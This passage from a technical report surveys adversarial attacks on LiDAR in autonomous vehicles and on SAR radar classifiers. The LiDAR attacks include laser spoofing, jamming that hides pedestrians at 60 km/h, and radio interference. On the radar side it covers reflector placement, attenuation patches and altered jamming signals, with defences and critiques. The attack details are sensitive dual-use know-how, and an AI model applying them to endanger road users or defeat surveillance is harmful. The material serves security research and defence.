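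Sun and colleagues also improved the laser equipment and could reliably place up to 200 false points in the output of a real VLP-16. Like Cao's, their success rates come from adding false points to recorded LiDAR data. But their attack needs no knowledge of the network, which makes it much closer to what an outsider could do.

### Empty space, shadows and motion

If the networks ignore the objects that should be hiding a car, a separate check can look for them. CARLO, which Sun and colleagues proposed in the same paper, examines the space inside each box that the network reports. A solid car would stop the laser beams, so beams that pass through the box and hit something behind it show that the space is empty. CARLO also looks at where the other points lie along the beams through the box. It works with existing networks and cut the average success rate of the attacks to 5.5 per cent. A redesigned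 network that first processes the scene from the LiDAR's viewpoint, where it is easier to see which objects hide others, cut the rate to 2.3 per cent.

Shadow-Catcher, which Hau and colleagues published in 2021, checks the area behind a detected object. A real car blocks the beams that would otherwise reach the road behind it, leaving a gap, or shadow, in the point cloud. If the LiDAR is 2 metres above the road and the car is 1.5 metres high and 10 metres away, the shadow is about 30 metres long. A ghost made of 60 points leaves most of that stretch of road visible. On KITTI recordings, Shadow-Catcher identified false shadows with more than 94 per cent accuracy. It also covered pedestrians and cyclists, which take fewer false points to forge than a car.

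A third check follows the object over time. A pulsed LiDAR has no Doppler measurement to check a ghost's movement against, so the software has to compare frames. A 2021 program by You, Hau and Demetriou predicts how objects will move and tests each new detection against the prediction. They reported catching more than 98 per cent of attacks in a preliminary test, also on recorded data. Such a program can easily catch a ghost car that appears from nowhere 5 metres ahead. A ghost that starts far away, where new cars normally come into view, and then behaves like a parked car would be much harder to catch.

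### When the attacker can draw the whole car

The low attack success rates against CARLO depended on the attacker being able to place no more than 200 points. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) used a better-focused laser and more exact timing to place between 6,131 and 7,950 points on a VLP-16. They did this from 2 to 10 metres away, indoors and outdoors, over an angle of more than 80 degrees. They could arrange the points into letters, a person or a car. Within one frame, the points were typically about 10 centimetres from their intended positions, and their positions varied by about 35 centimetres between frames.

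A nearby car needs about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so an attacker with this equipment can imitate one completely. The attack doesn't depend on a weakness in the network, because even a perfect network would report a car. The researchers point out that this may make defences such as CARLO ineffective. This is because the LiDAR no longer reports the object a beam actually hit when a strong false pulse overrides the real echo. A dense ghost therefore has no visible beams passing through it, and it removes the road behind it from the point cloud, which creates a shadow. Some LiDARs also report a second, weaker return for each pulse, which might still reveal the road.

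Comparing frames is still useful because, at ten frames a second, an error of 35 centimetres from one frame to the next looks like a sudden change in speed of 3.5 metres a second. A tracker that averages over many frames would smooth this out, so the check has to use the individual positions.

Sato and colleagues found that earlier researchers had also overestimated what an attacker could do on different sensors. Nearly all of them had tested only the VLP-16 and assumed that an attacker could place points in a chosen pattern on other LiDARs too. The team tested injection on seven sensors and could place points in a chosen pattern on only one.

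| LiDAR | What hinders a chosen pattern | False points in one frame |
|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | Nothing | 6,523 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Two lasers fire at once | 9,711 |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprint | 113 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 |

On the VLP-32c, every false pulse creates two points at the same distance, because the sensor receives two echoes at once. The other five sensors are newer designs that vary their pulses, a feature originally meant to let several LiDARs work side by side. Random timing prevents the attacker from knowing when the next pulse will leave. If the sensor fires 100 nanoseconds earlier or later than expected, the false point lands 15 metres from its intended place. A fingerprinted LiDAR sends pulses in pairs, varies the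 gap between the two pulses, and accepts only echoes with the same gap.

The Horizon recorded more false points than any other sensor, but these points were at random distances, so the number of false points alone isn't enough to tell whether an attacker could create a ghost vehicle.

### Three thousand, seven thousand or sixteen thousand points

The highest count of false points on the VLP-16 comes from an attack that doesn't use a laser. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) directed radio-frequency interference at the sensor. The wiring inside picks it up like an antenna, and the LiDAR's electronics treat the resulting signal as light that has reached the detector. The researchers could control where the false points appeared by varying the strength of the interference over time. They claim more than 16,000 points on a VLP-16, compared with fewer than 3,000 for the best laser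 attack at the same rotation speed.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the roughly 7,000 points that others cite for lasers. The ten measurements by Sato and colleagues on the same type of sensor average about 6,800. Two differences probably explain the gap. First, the comparison in PhantomLiDAR seems to be with PLA-LiDAR, a 2023 laser attack by some of the same researchers, rather than with Sato's stronger equipment. Second, the count depends on how fast the sensor spins. A LiDAR fires at a fixed rate, so doubling the rotation speed halves both the pulses per turn and the points an attacker places across the same angle. *ATLAS*, a simulation benchmark (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), lists up to 4,200 points for PLA-LiDAR. Converting that number to a faster rotation could easily bring it below 3,000.

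Sato's counts fit a speed of ten turns a second almost exactly, since 82.7 degrees of such a turn contain about 6,600 pulses. If PhantomLiDAR's sensor turned at the same speed, its advantage over the best laser would be a factor of about 2.4 instead of more than five. Its number of forged points would still equal more than half of all the points in a turn. Interference can get into the circuits whichever way the sensor head is facing, whereas a laser has to shine into the optics.

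Jin and colleagues tested electromagnetic interference on five commercial LiDARs. They added points, erased points, shifted distances by up to 10 centimetres and made two models shut down until someone restarted them. They report hiding an object from 5 metres away. The forged signal enters between the light detector and the software that measures the signal's timing, so better optical filters would not stop it. Shielding is the more obvious defence.

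### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Randomizing a LiDAR's pulse timing protects it from attackers who want to inject a chosen pattern of points, but they can erase an object without one. Sato's 2023 experiments included a jamming attack that floods the sensor with pulses faster than it fires its own. Whenever the LiDAR should detect an echo from a pedestrian, it receives a false pulse that is earlier or stronger, and the pedestrian's points scatter to random distances. The attack affects only the part of the scene that the attacker's laser covers.

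Road tests followed in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented in 2025. Earlier attacks on moving vehicles had involved very low speeds. In one PLA-LiDAR test, also described in the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), attacker and victim moved side by side, so their relative speed was close to zero. Sato's team put the laser beside a private test road and aimed it automatically at a LiDAR on an approaching car, which a person drove at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres away.

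Without an attack, the detection software supplied by the maker of the Livox Horizon found a pedestrian near the road in every frame at distances between 20 and 30 metres. Under attack, with the car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, it missed the pedestrian in 96 per cent of frames in that range and in every frame beyond 30 metres. The car needs about 20 metres to brake from that speed, even without any reaction time, so it may not be able to stop in time once the software detects the pedestrian again.

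To get past fingerprinting, the team fired even faster, so that some pairs of pulses would have the right gap by chance. They fired only while the LiDAR was scanning the pedestrian, which let the laser cool in between. In a stationary outdoor test, the attack kept PointPillars, a widely used neural network, from detecting a car 12 metres from a Hesai XT32 in 98 per cent of the frames over 15 seconds.

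The road results against fingerprinting on the Hesai AT128 are clear only beyond 50 metres, where the network always found the pedestrian without the attack and never found them with it. At 60 kilometres an hour, the attack succeeded in every frame beyond 40 metres and in half of the frames between 20 and 30 metres. But at 20 to 30 metres the network missed the pedestrian in 51 per cent of frames without any attack, so the experiment shows no effect at that distance.

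### A ghost wall on a real road

The same team also tried to create a false object, this time against the older VLP-32c, which has no random timing. They placed a false wall at a fixed position on the road while the car approached at 60 kilometres an hour. Between 20 and 30 metres from the wall, the LiDAR recorded an average of 1,016 false points per frame, spread over about 10 degrees, which makes the wall roughly 4.5 metres wide at 25 metres. In the laboratory, the same LiDAR model had recorded nearly ten times as many false points, mostly because they covered 73 degrees instead of 10. The wall on the road was almost as dense within its narrower angle.

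These were points in a recording, and nobody measured whether a neural network would have reported an obstacle. The driver controlled the car throughout.

For the final test, Sato and colleagues used a small automated vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Travelling at 15 kilometres an hour, it stopped in front of the ghost wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. In a separate removal test at 5 kilometres an hour, it hit an inflatable model the size of an SUV, which it had avoided without the attack. A forged LiDAR signal sent over the air had thus passed all four stages of a deception, from the sensor to the brakes.

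However, the vehicle in this test found obstacles by rule-based clustering, not with a learned model, and such a program treats any dense wall of points as an obstacle. The experiment doesn't show whether a neural network trained to detect cars and pedestrians would ignore the wall, or whether it would accept a much sparser ghost shaped like a car.

There is strong evidence that attacks can hide real objects from neural networks at speed, and that a ghost can change a car's driving decision at low speed. The team had nowhere to test the attack safely on a self-driving car at 60 kilometres an hour, but they expect the effects to carry over. Before publishing, they informed companies that use LiDAR, which may have countermeasures that an open-source system lacks.

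### Better detectors, easier to deceive

Most of these experiments used networks that are now several years old. ATLAS, from June 2026, tests nine detectors published between 2021 and 2026, but only on altered recordings, without firing lasers at a real sensor. Zhang and colleagues used recordings from Waymo, the American robotaxi company. They copied the points of real cars from one scene and inserted between 100 and 1,000 of those points into another, usually 15 to 20 metres ahead. They also calculated which real points the ghost would hide. An attack counted as a success if the network drew a box that closely matched the intended ghost.

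The success rates ranged from 7 to 54 per cent, lower than the 80 per cent that Sun and colleagues reported, but the ghosts were farther away, the networks were newer and the test required an accurate bounding box. Ghosts that stood still on the road, like a parked car, usually worked better than ghosts that kept a constant distance from the victim.

The detectors that did best on ordinary traffic tended to report the most ghosts. When the attack added the most points and the ghost was stationary, CenterPoint, the weakest detector in normal use, reported 32 per cent of the false cars, while MSF-8f, one of the three strongest, reported 54 per cent. MSF-8f's score on the standard benchmark fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, so a developer who looked only at that score would not notice the problem. When the attack removed points instead, the stronger detectors found more of the hidden cars.

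Zhang and colleagues blame a common training method. To give a network more examples, developers copy cars from some scenes and paste them into others, often without accounting for which objects would hide others. The network learns to treat a car-shaped group of points as a car even where the rest of the scene makes that impossible. This would also explain what Sun and colleagues found six years earlier.

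The evidence for this explanation is indirect. When the researchers added a memory of the scene to one detector, the rate at which it reported ghosts rose by about 3 percentage points, although the memory should have helped it reject them. They infer that training is at fault. But the average increase across the six versions of the attack is about 2.4 points, and in one version the rate fell slightly. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would be a more convincing test.

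Several of the nine detectors combine up to 32 successive frames, but this does not provide the comparison over time described above. In the removal tests, the strongest detector missed about 85 per cent of the hidden cars during an attack. One clean frame reduced this to about 10 per cent, although the other 31 frames in its memory were still corrupted. The network relied mainly on the latest frame and used the earlier ones to refine the result. These networks had learned to remember hidden cars but not to treat new ones as suspect.

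ATLAS also makes generous assumptions about what the attacker can do. Its removal rates come from the AT128, which lost 90 per cent of its points even when the attack covered 60 degrees, while the XT32 lost only 38 per cent at that width. Its ghosts have a chosen shape, which an attacker could produce on only one of the seven LiDARs in Sato's laboratory tests, and it is unknown whether anyone could do so on Waymo's sensor. These assumptions may affect the comparison between detectors less than the success rates. Zhang and colleagues leave testing with a real laser to future work.

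### Making the pulses harder to predict

The findings on random timing also apply to localization, in which robots and cars work out their own position by matching the LiDAR point cloud to a map or to earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an attack that disrupted this process on a real, moving robot by adding false points. The attack in its successor, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), works only if the attacker knows the sensor's scanning pattern, and it may have little effect on LiDARs with random timing or fingerprints. The newer sensors are therefore a substantial improvement against attacks that add points.

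Removal is harder to prevent. Sato and colleagues recommend that makers vary the timing and fingerprints as much as possible, since the existing versions only had to keep neighbouring LiDARs from disturbing each other. A more complicated fingerprint needs more pulses, though, and because eye safety limits how much laser light a car may emit, each pulse would have to be weaker, which shortens the sensor's range. More simply, they suggest that the car slow down when it detects the conspicuous cloud of random points left by a flood of pulses, even if it can't tell what the points conceal.

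Two proposals from 2026 try to keep LiDAR measurements accurate during an attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* describes a neural network that reconstructs the scene from the full record of light reaching the sensor, in which a real echo may survive among the false pulses. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (October) describes a LiDAR chip that randomly varies features of each shot and is meant to measure distance only from its own echoes. Its designers assume that an attacker may know how the defence works and can send pulses of any timing and strength, but can't predict the random features. Under that assumption, an attacker can't forge a pulse before the LiDAR fires, but one who copies each pulse as it arrives could still, in principle, place a ghost farther away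 than the copying device.

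## Reflectors that change what a classifier sees in a radar image

A few metal reflectors on or beside a tank can make a neural network mistake it for a different vehicle in a radar image. Researchers have reported this for up to 99 per cent of images, but only in simulations that added the reflectors' calculated effect to real radar images of vehicles.

The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which aircraft and satellites use to picture the ground at night and through cloud. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) note in *SAIPAS* that the company ICEYE was operating 48 SAR satellites by June 2025. People find SAR images hard to interpret, so anyone who collects many of them is likely to rely on automatic target recognition. That difficulty also means an attacker doesn't have to make alterations to the images inconspicuous.

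The fault lies in the learned model, because a reflector returns a genuine echo and the perfect network imagined in the first section would still recognise a tank with some extra metal on it.

### How a moving radar forms an image

Like any other radar, a SAR measures distance from the delay of the echo. The radar used in most of these experiments had a bandwidth of 591 MHz, enough to separate objects 25 centimetres apart in range. Separating objects that lie side by side is harder. At this radar's wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, an antenna 1 metre wide produces a beam about 156 metres wide at a distance of 5 kilometres, and echoes from everything at the same distance within that beam arrive at the same moment.

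The aircraft's movement lets the radar separate points that are close together along the direction of flight. As the aircraft flies past, the distance to each point on the ground changes slightly differently, and so does the phase of its echo. Suppose the aircraft flies 255 metres while the radar observes a vehicle 5 kilometres away, so that the line of sight turns by 2.9 degrees. Over that path, the phase difference between the echoes from two points 30 centimetres apart along the direction of flight changes by one full cycle, which is just enough to separate them. A fixed antenna would have to be about 500 metres long to do the same.

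Lemeire and colleagues assume a speed of 50 metres a second and 1,200 pulses a second, so this short flight lasts about 5 seconds and uses about 6,000 pulses. The radar stores the echoes in a grid, with one row per pulse and one column per delay. Software then compresses the grid in both directions, much as a matched filter compresses a single pulse. Compressing along the rows gives distance, and compressing down the columns gives position along the flight path. Each pixel in the final image shows the strength of the combined echo from one small patch of ground.

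### Why a tank becomes a few bright points

At this resolution, a vehicle 6 metres long and 3 metres wide covers about 20 by 10 cells, most of which are dim. Smooth armour acts like a mirror at a wavelength of 3 centimetres and usually reflects the wave away from the radar. The bright points come mainly from places where plates meet at right angles and send the wave back towards its source. The image shows a dark shadow behind the vehicle, where the beam doesn't reach.

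Engineers therefore describe a vehicle as a sum of separate scatterers. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, use a model in which the echo at frequency f and viewing angle φ is, apart from one minor factor,

E = Σᵢ Aᵢ · (jf/f₀)^αᵢ · exp(−j4πf(xᵢ cos φ + yᵢ sin φ)/c) · sinc(2πfLᵢ sin(φ − βᵢ)/c).

Scatterer i has strength Aᵢ, position (xᵢ, yᵢ) and length Lᵢ, and it faces direction βᵢ. The radar's centre frequency is f₀. The exponent αᵢ depends on the scatterer's shape and is 1 for a corner made of flat plates and 0 for a sphere. The function sinc u = (sin u)/u equals 1 when a long edge faces the radar squarely and drops quickly as the edge turns away.

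This last term explains why a vehicle looks so different from different directions. A straight edge 3 metres long returns a strong echo only within about 0.3 degrees of the perpendicular, whereas a corner made of three plates returns one over about 90 degrees. Turning the vehicle a few degrees can remove one of the brightest features in the image and bring out another.

### One set of vehicles from the 1990s

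Most published results use a single set of images, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory produced it in the 1990s with an airborne radar from Sandia National Laboratories. It contains ten types of vehicle, mostly Soviet, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, an anti-aircraft gun, a lorry and a bulldozer. The standard version has 2,747 training images, taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, and 2,425 test images, taken at 15 degrees. They show each vehicle from all sides, in steps of a degree or two.

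The review *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers both one-dimensional range profiles and two-dimensional radar images. It lists 14 studies that attacked classifiers of two-dimensional images. Thirteen of them used the MSTAR dataset. Only three of the 14 considered how to carry out the attack physically, and all three assumed a stationary vehicle in a single image.

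MSTAR makes recognition look easier than it is. The standard version has only one vehicle of each type, which appears in both the training and the test images. Networks typically classify 94 to 99 per cent of the test images correctly, but this is weak evidence that they would recognise another tank of the same type in a different field. Each image also has one vehicle near its centre, and the network assigns it one of ten labels, none of which is for empty ground. These experiments can therefore show that reflectors change a vehicle's label, but not that they make empty ground look like a vehicle to the classifier.

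### Why an attacker can't repaint the pixels

The first attacks on SAR classifiers altered pixels directly, like the attacks on photographs described earlier. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, point out that the image is formed inside the radar system. An attacker would have to break into that system to change pixels freely, while someone on the ground can only change the echoes it receives.

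A single reflector produces a bright spot and weaker side lobes that spread across the image, so its echo always affects more than one pixel. Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) stress in *SAR-AE-SFP* that a pixel records the sum of many echoes, including their phases. An additional echo can therefore brighten or darken a pixel, depending on whether it is in phase with the others. A reflector on the ground in the shadow behind a vehicle adds almost nothing because the beam doesn't reach it.

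Many pixel changes are also too delicate to survive ordinary image processing. Peng and colleagues tested a standard method that searches for the smallest change that works. It fooled eight networks in 99.8 per cent of images, but in only 0.2 per cent after a slight blur. With two simulated scatterers, the rate fell only from 77.1 to 62.6 per cent. But another pixel method, which makes larger changes, still fooled the networks in 81.1 per cent of blurred images, so an attack's surviving a blur doesn't show that somebody could build it.

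### One, two or three added scatterers

Peng and colleagues' method, SMGAA, allows only changes that the scattering model can produce. It solves

maximise L(x + I(Θ), y),

where x is the original image, y is its correct label and I(Θ) is the calculated image of the added scatterers. The list Θ holds their positions, strengths and shapes. The loss L grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct one. The computer starts from 100 random arrangements and improves each in up to 90 steps, sometimes accepting a step that makes matters worse so that the search doesn't get stuck.

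The researchers tested SMGAA on 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight networks had classified correctly. Adding a single scatterer changed the label in about half of the cases. In one example, a network labelled a self-propelled gun as a tank with 97 per cent confidence.

SMGAA chooses initial reflector positions on the vehicle or in its shadow. Ye and colleagues at the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory object to using the shadow because the radar doesn't illuminate it, it falls somewhere else when the radar looks from another direction, and objects on the ground don't move with the vehicle. They therefore add a score to the calculation that rewards positions on the vehicle. They tested the method on 100 MSTAR images.

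| Added scatterers | Peng and colleagues: average for eight networks (range) | Ye and colleagues: average for nine networks (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% (40–67%) | about 67% (50–89%) |
| 2 | 77% (63–87%) | about 82% (72–96%) |
| 3 | 87% (75–93%) | about 87% (77–100%) |

The samples and some of the networks differ, so the table can't rank the two methods, but it shows that keeping the scatterers on the vehicle need not weaken the attack. Ye and colleagues also compared their method with SMGAA directly, after deleting every SMGAA scatterer that was outside the vehicle. With three scatterers, SMGAA then succeeded in only about 63 per cent of cases on average. This shows how much SMGAA depends on scatterers outside the vehicle, but it is not a fair measure of the method as designed.

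Some of the attack's strength may come from the way software prepares the images. Classifiers often rescale each image so that its brightest point has the value 1, so a very bright reflector makes the whole vehicle dimmer. Peng and colleagues normally kept the added scatterers no brighter than the vehicle's brightest point. In a smaller test, they allowed a single scatterer to be up to 1.5 decibels brighter, and the attack's average success rate rose from 46 to 79 per cent. A fixed brightness scale would remove this advantage.

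Both teams mainly tested white-box attacks. When Peng and colleagues computed three scatterers for one network and tried them on the others, the success rate averaged 26 per cent. Both teams also computed a new arrangement for every image, so a crew would have to know exactly where the radar would be and rearrange the metal each time the radar came from another direction.

### When the viewing direction is unknown

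Lemeire and colleagues tried to find a single arrangement that works from all directions. Their method uses trihedral reflectors, three metal plates joined at right angles like the corner of a box. An incoming wave bounces off the plates and returns in the direction it came from. Each reflector covers about a quarter of the circle, so four of them, facing in four directions, cover the whole circle.

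The simulation adds up 15 possible paths through each reflector, with one, two or three bounces. It then passes the resulting echo through the same processing steps as a SAR image and adds it to the MSTAR image. To find the best arrangement, the computer maximises the loss averaged over N views:

(1/N) Σₙ L(xₙ + Iₙ(Θ), y).

This works like expectation over transformation, but with viewing angles instead of photographic distortions. For four reflectors, Θ contains 13 numbers: two coordinates and a tilt for each reflector, plus one reflector's compass direction, which determines the directions of the other three. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the better arrangements in a group of 40, gave the best results.

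| Reflectors | Viewing angles | Share of images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known exactly | 99.2% |
| 1 | Known to within 45° | 47.3% |
| 3 | Unknown | 40.7% |
| 4 | Unknown, optimised on views 10° apart | 69.1% |
| 4 | Unknown, optimised on views 90° apart | 37.0% |
| 4 | Unknown, reflectors placed at random | 7.4% |
| 8 | Unknown | 82.2% |

The highest figure, 99.2 per cent, comes from an easy test. The simulated attacker pointed one reflector straight at the radar, chose its position for a single image and measured success on that same image. Earlier studies tested their attacks under the same assumption.

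The 37.0 per cent result is for one fixed arrangement of four reflectors that had to work from every direction around the vehicle, although the computer optimised it using views from only about four directions at each height. Between those directions, the vehicle's own bright points appear and disappear and each reflector changes in strength, so a position that misleads the network from the front may have no effect from 40 degrees to the side. When the views were 10 degrees apart, the success rate was 69.1 per cent, so the sparse views account for about 32 of the 62 percentage points between the highest figure and the 37.0 per cent. The other 30 points come from using one arrangement for every direction and from testing it on new images.

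The result for random placement shows that the extra bright points must be positioned to exploit the network's particular errors, as with the metal panels that hid a car from RODNet. Other networks share some of these errors. An arrangement computed for AConvNet, a network designed for SAR images, fooled the general image network AlexNet in 76.9 per cent of cases, more often than it fooled AConvNet itself. Other pairs of networks gave lower rates.

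An attacker may be able to work out roughly the angle from which a satellite radar will view a target, because satellites follow predictable orbits, but an aircraft can approach from any side. In either case, the attacker also needs to know the radar's technical specifications.

### What the simulations leave out

The images come from airborne radar measurements of real vehicles, with the reflectors added by calculation. Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system and that all evaluations in the field are simulations. Their calculation for a single reflector has better support because it builds on a 1995 method whose predictions closely matched measurements.

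Lemeire and colleagues had to assume how strong the reflector was relative to the vehicle, because MSTAR stores brightness on an arbitrary scale. They set the peak of a reflector with 30-centimetre sides to half the average brightness of the vehicles' brightest points. The textbook formula for the radar cross-section of a corner with square plates facing the radar is 12πa⁴/λ², where a is the length of a side and λ is the radar's wavelength. It gives about 310 square metres for this reflector, several times the figure for a Boeing 747 in the first section. If the reflector were brighter than the vehicle in a real image, the attack would not necessarily work better, because Peng and colleagues found that making a scatterer either stronger or weaker after the calculation made their attack less effective.

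The simulation also leaves out waves that bounce between the reflectors and the hull, doesn't check whether the vehicle hides a reflector from the radar, and assumes exact placement. Some of the calculated positions could obstruct moving parts or optical sensors, and reflectors on the ground lose their effect as soon as the vehicle drives away.

Measuring one vehicle from a few directions, with and without reflectors, would test many of these assumptions. A radar test chamber with a turntable might be enough to start, before anyone pays for a flight.

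### Making ships fade from the image

Detection is harder than classification because a detector must find objects in a larger scene before labeling them. An attacker can weaken an object's echo to hide it from the detector.

In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (April 2026), Zhang, Qin and Wang computed a pattern of brightness to subtract from ships in SAR images. They tested it on 100 images with YOLOv5, a widely used detector, and had full access to the network. The detector missed 4 per cent of the ships without the attack and 41 per cent with it.

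The method used each ship's location to fit the patch to the ship. The researchers placed the rival patches at random, which may explain part of their method's lead. They changed only finished images, but they suggest that a jammer could produce the same effect by sending a signal that partly cancels the ship's echo.

To weaken an echo by 10 decibels through cancellation, a signal of exactly the same strength has to arrive within about 18 degrees of opposite phase, which at a wavelength of 3 centimetres allows a path error of about 1.6 millimetres. The jammer would have to maintain this accuracy for every bright part of the ship while the radar flies past. Subtracting brightness from a finished image avoids this problem because it ignores phase.

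A coating that reflects less would be simpler. Cui and colleagues simulated one on a 3D model of a jeep by changing how strongly each small piece of the surface reflects, so that the jeep resembled the surrounding ground. They recalculated the radar image by tracing rays, which accounts for shadows and waves that bounce more than once. They report that the method worked over 30 per cent better than pixel attacks against convolutional networks, the type usually used for images. They didn't identify a material with the calculated properties.

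### Could reflectors create a vehicle on empty ground?

None of these experiments made a detector detect a vehicle on empty ground. The closest result was a side effect of the attenuation patch, which raised the number of false ships YOLOv5 detected in 100 images from about 4 to about 102. But the patch altered only the area around real ships, so many of these may have been fragments of a ship that YOLOv5 no longer detected as one object.

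It is physically easy to add a bright point to a SAR image, since a reflector on an empty field produces one. A repeater could also create points away from its own position. The radar ghosts in earlier sections always lay in the direction of the repeater, but a SAR works out an object's position along the flight path from how the echo's phase changes between pulses, and a repeater can control that phase. Motion can displace an object in the image even without deception. In the example of a radar 5 kilometres away and moving at 50 metres a second, a vehicle driving towards the radar at 1 metre a second appears about 100 metres from its true position.

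To place a sharp false point elsewhere, the repeater has to reproduce the changing distance between the aircraft and that point. If the aircraft is at distance r from the repeater and r′ from the false point, each pulse needs an additional delay of 2(r′ − r)/c and a matching change of phase. Both distances change during the flight, so the repeater needs an accurate enough estimate of the aircraft's path to keep the phase right over thousands of pulses, because errors would blur the point.

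Lemeire and colleagues describe two simulated designs, SAR-PeGA and MIGAA, that change the phase of a radar echo in a calculated pattern. Both were designed to make a classifier mislabel a real vehicle. MIGAA uses a surface whose reflection can switch phase. Using similar signals to create the image of a whole vehicle would require many points with believable strengths, arranged as they would appear from the radar's direction.

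The false vehicle would also lack a shadow. If the radar looks down at 15 degrees, a tank 2.3 metres high casts a shadow about 8.6 metres long. Reflectors on flat ground or signals from a repeater would leave the ground behind the false tank visible. A program could check for the missing shadow, as Shadow-Catcher does with LiDAR. Peng and colleagues describe the vehicle and its shadow as the most informative parts of the image, so a network may already use the shadow to some extent. A full-size dummy tank would pass a shadow check because it casts a real shadow.

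### Do the networks recognise the vehicle or the field?

Networks trained on SAR images appear to rely partly on the background. In *SRAW-Attack* (January 2026), Zhang, Qin and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. In their examples, it highlighted the ground more than the vehicle. They also cite earlier studies that found a link between background and classification.

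MSTAR makes this shortcut possible. According to Lemeire and colleagues, all the images of one vehicle type show the same scene, so the ground pattern may help identify the vehicle. SRAW-Attack also randomly split the MSTAR images into training and test sets, so a test image can be almost identical to a training image taken from a direction one degree away, with the same ground behind the vehicle.

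The attack distorts the image as if it were printed on a rubber sheet, by moving nine control points in a three-by-three grid. The middle point, on the vehicle, may move only a little, and the eight around it may move farther. With full access to each of eight networks, the attack changed the label in 78.6 per cent of images on average, compared with 74.1 per cent for the best rival method.

The success rate alone doesn't prove that the networks rely on the background, because moving the outer points warps the whole image, including the vehicle. The lead over the rival method is also small. A more convincing test would be to erase the vehicle and measure how often the networks still identify it from the background.

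One of Peng and colleagues' results seems to suggest the opposite. A single scatterer that started in the background succeeded in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent for one that started on the vehicle or in its shadow. Both findings can be true, because a network may use the texture of a whole field and still be little affected by one extra bright point in it.

SRAW is a purely digital attack, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its distortion would be difficult to produce with a real radar. The finding about the background matters more for anyone who wants to use these networks, because a network that has learned to rely on the field around a tank may fail when the same tank stands in a different field, even without an attacker.

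### Training a network to expect reflectors

Peng and colleagues also tested adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images with correct labels. They trained AConvNet on attacks that were updated as the network learned, each with three scatterers. To save time, they used a weaker version of SMGAA in training and the full version in the test. For comparison, they trained another copy with PGD, a standard attack that changes pixels. The table shows the share of images each copy classified correctly.

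| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with scatterers | Training with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 added scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| 2 added scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| 3 added scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| Pixels altered with PGD | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Training with scatterers made the network much harder to fool and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by less than one percentage point. Three scatterers still fooled it more than half of the time. The gains depend on the same scattering model as the attack, so they would carry over to real reflectors only as far as that model is accurate.

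Training with PGD, a pixel attack, gave almost no protection against scatterers. It did somewhat better against the rubber-sheet distortion, whose success rate on ResNet fell from 81.7 to 63.0 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' test. A developer who tests a SAR classifier only against pixel attacks could therefore badly overestimate its resistance to metal reflectors on the ground.

Training with scatterers made the network more vulnerable to pixel attacks, lowering its accuracy against PGD from 41.9 to 13.4 per cent. An attacker who can only place reflectors around a tank can't exploit this weakness, but someone with access to the computer that stores the images could.

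## Altered jamming signals against networks that recognise jamming

Researchers are developing neural networks that recognise which kind of jamming a radar faces, so that the radar can choose a suitable response. A jammer can cause such a network to choose the wrong label by slightly altering its signal, and the radar may then keep false targets it should have rejected. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, report that their altered signals fooled unfamiliar networks about 67 per cent of the time on average. All the evidence in the study, which comes from China's National University of Defense Technology, is from simulation.

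The attack combines a forged return with a small alteration to the signal, two kinds of deception that earlier sections treated separately. The forged return creates a peak after the matched filter, whatever the network does, and the alteration exploits errors in the network. Researchers in this field define "jamming" more broadly than this report does, and include false targets, which they call deceptive jamming.

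### Why a radar would identify its jammer

After the matched filter, a false target appears as a peak, just as a real target does. *AWSPNet* (Jia, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the raw echo from before the filter, which still contains traces of how the jammer copied the pulse. One common type of repeater records a short slice of the pulse, sends it back, and records another slice before the pulse has ended. This leaves gaps in the signal that no longer show clearly after filtering.

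Jia's program slides a window along the received signal, identifies what each window contains and suppresses the jamming. In simulation, the network labelled 90.45 per cent of cases correctly when the signal had a quarter of the noise's power.

Later processing may depend on how the network labels the jamming. In *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) help a network recognise targets despite this slicing type of jamming by giving it a model of the distortion the jamming causes. A radar that misidentified the jamming would supply the wrong model. A radar that mistook a repeater's signal for noise jamming might also change frequency, but the repeater would copy the new frequency and the false targets would continue.

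In *Radar Jamming Waveform Optimization Method Based on Self-Adaption DeepFool Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Li and Zhang (2024) had already looked for the smallest change to a jamming signal that would make a network mislabel it. They tested three common image networks in simulation and reported a large drop in accuracy. Xing and colleagues wanted their changes to work on unknown networks too, and to survive distortion on the way to the receiver.

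### A small change to the whole signal

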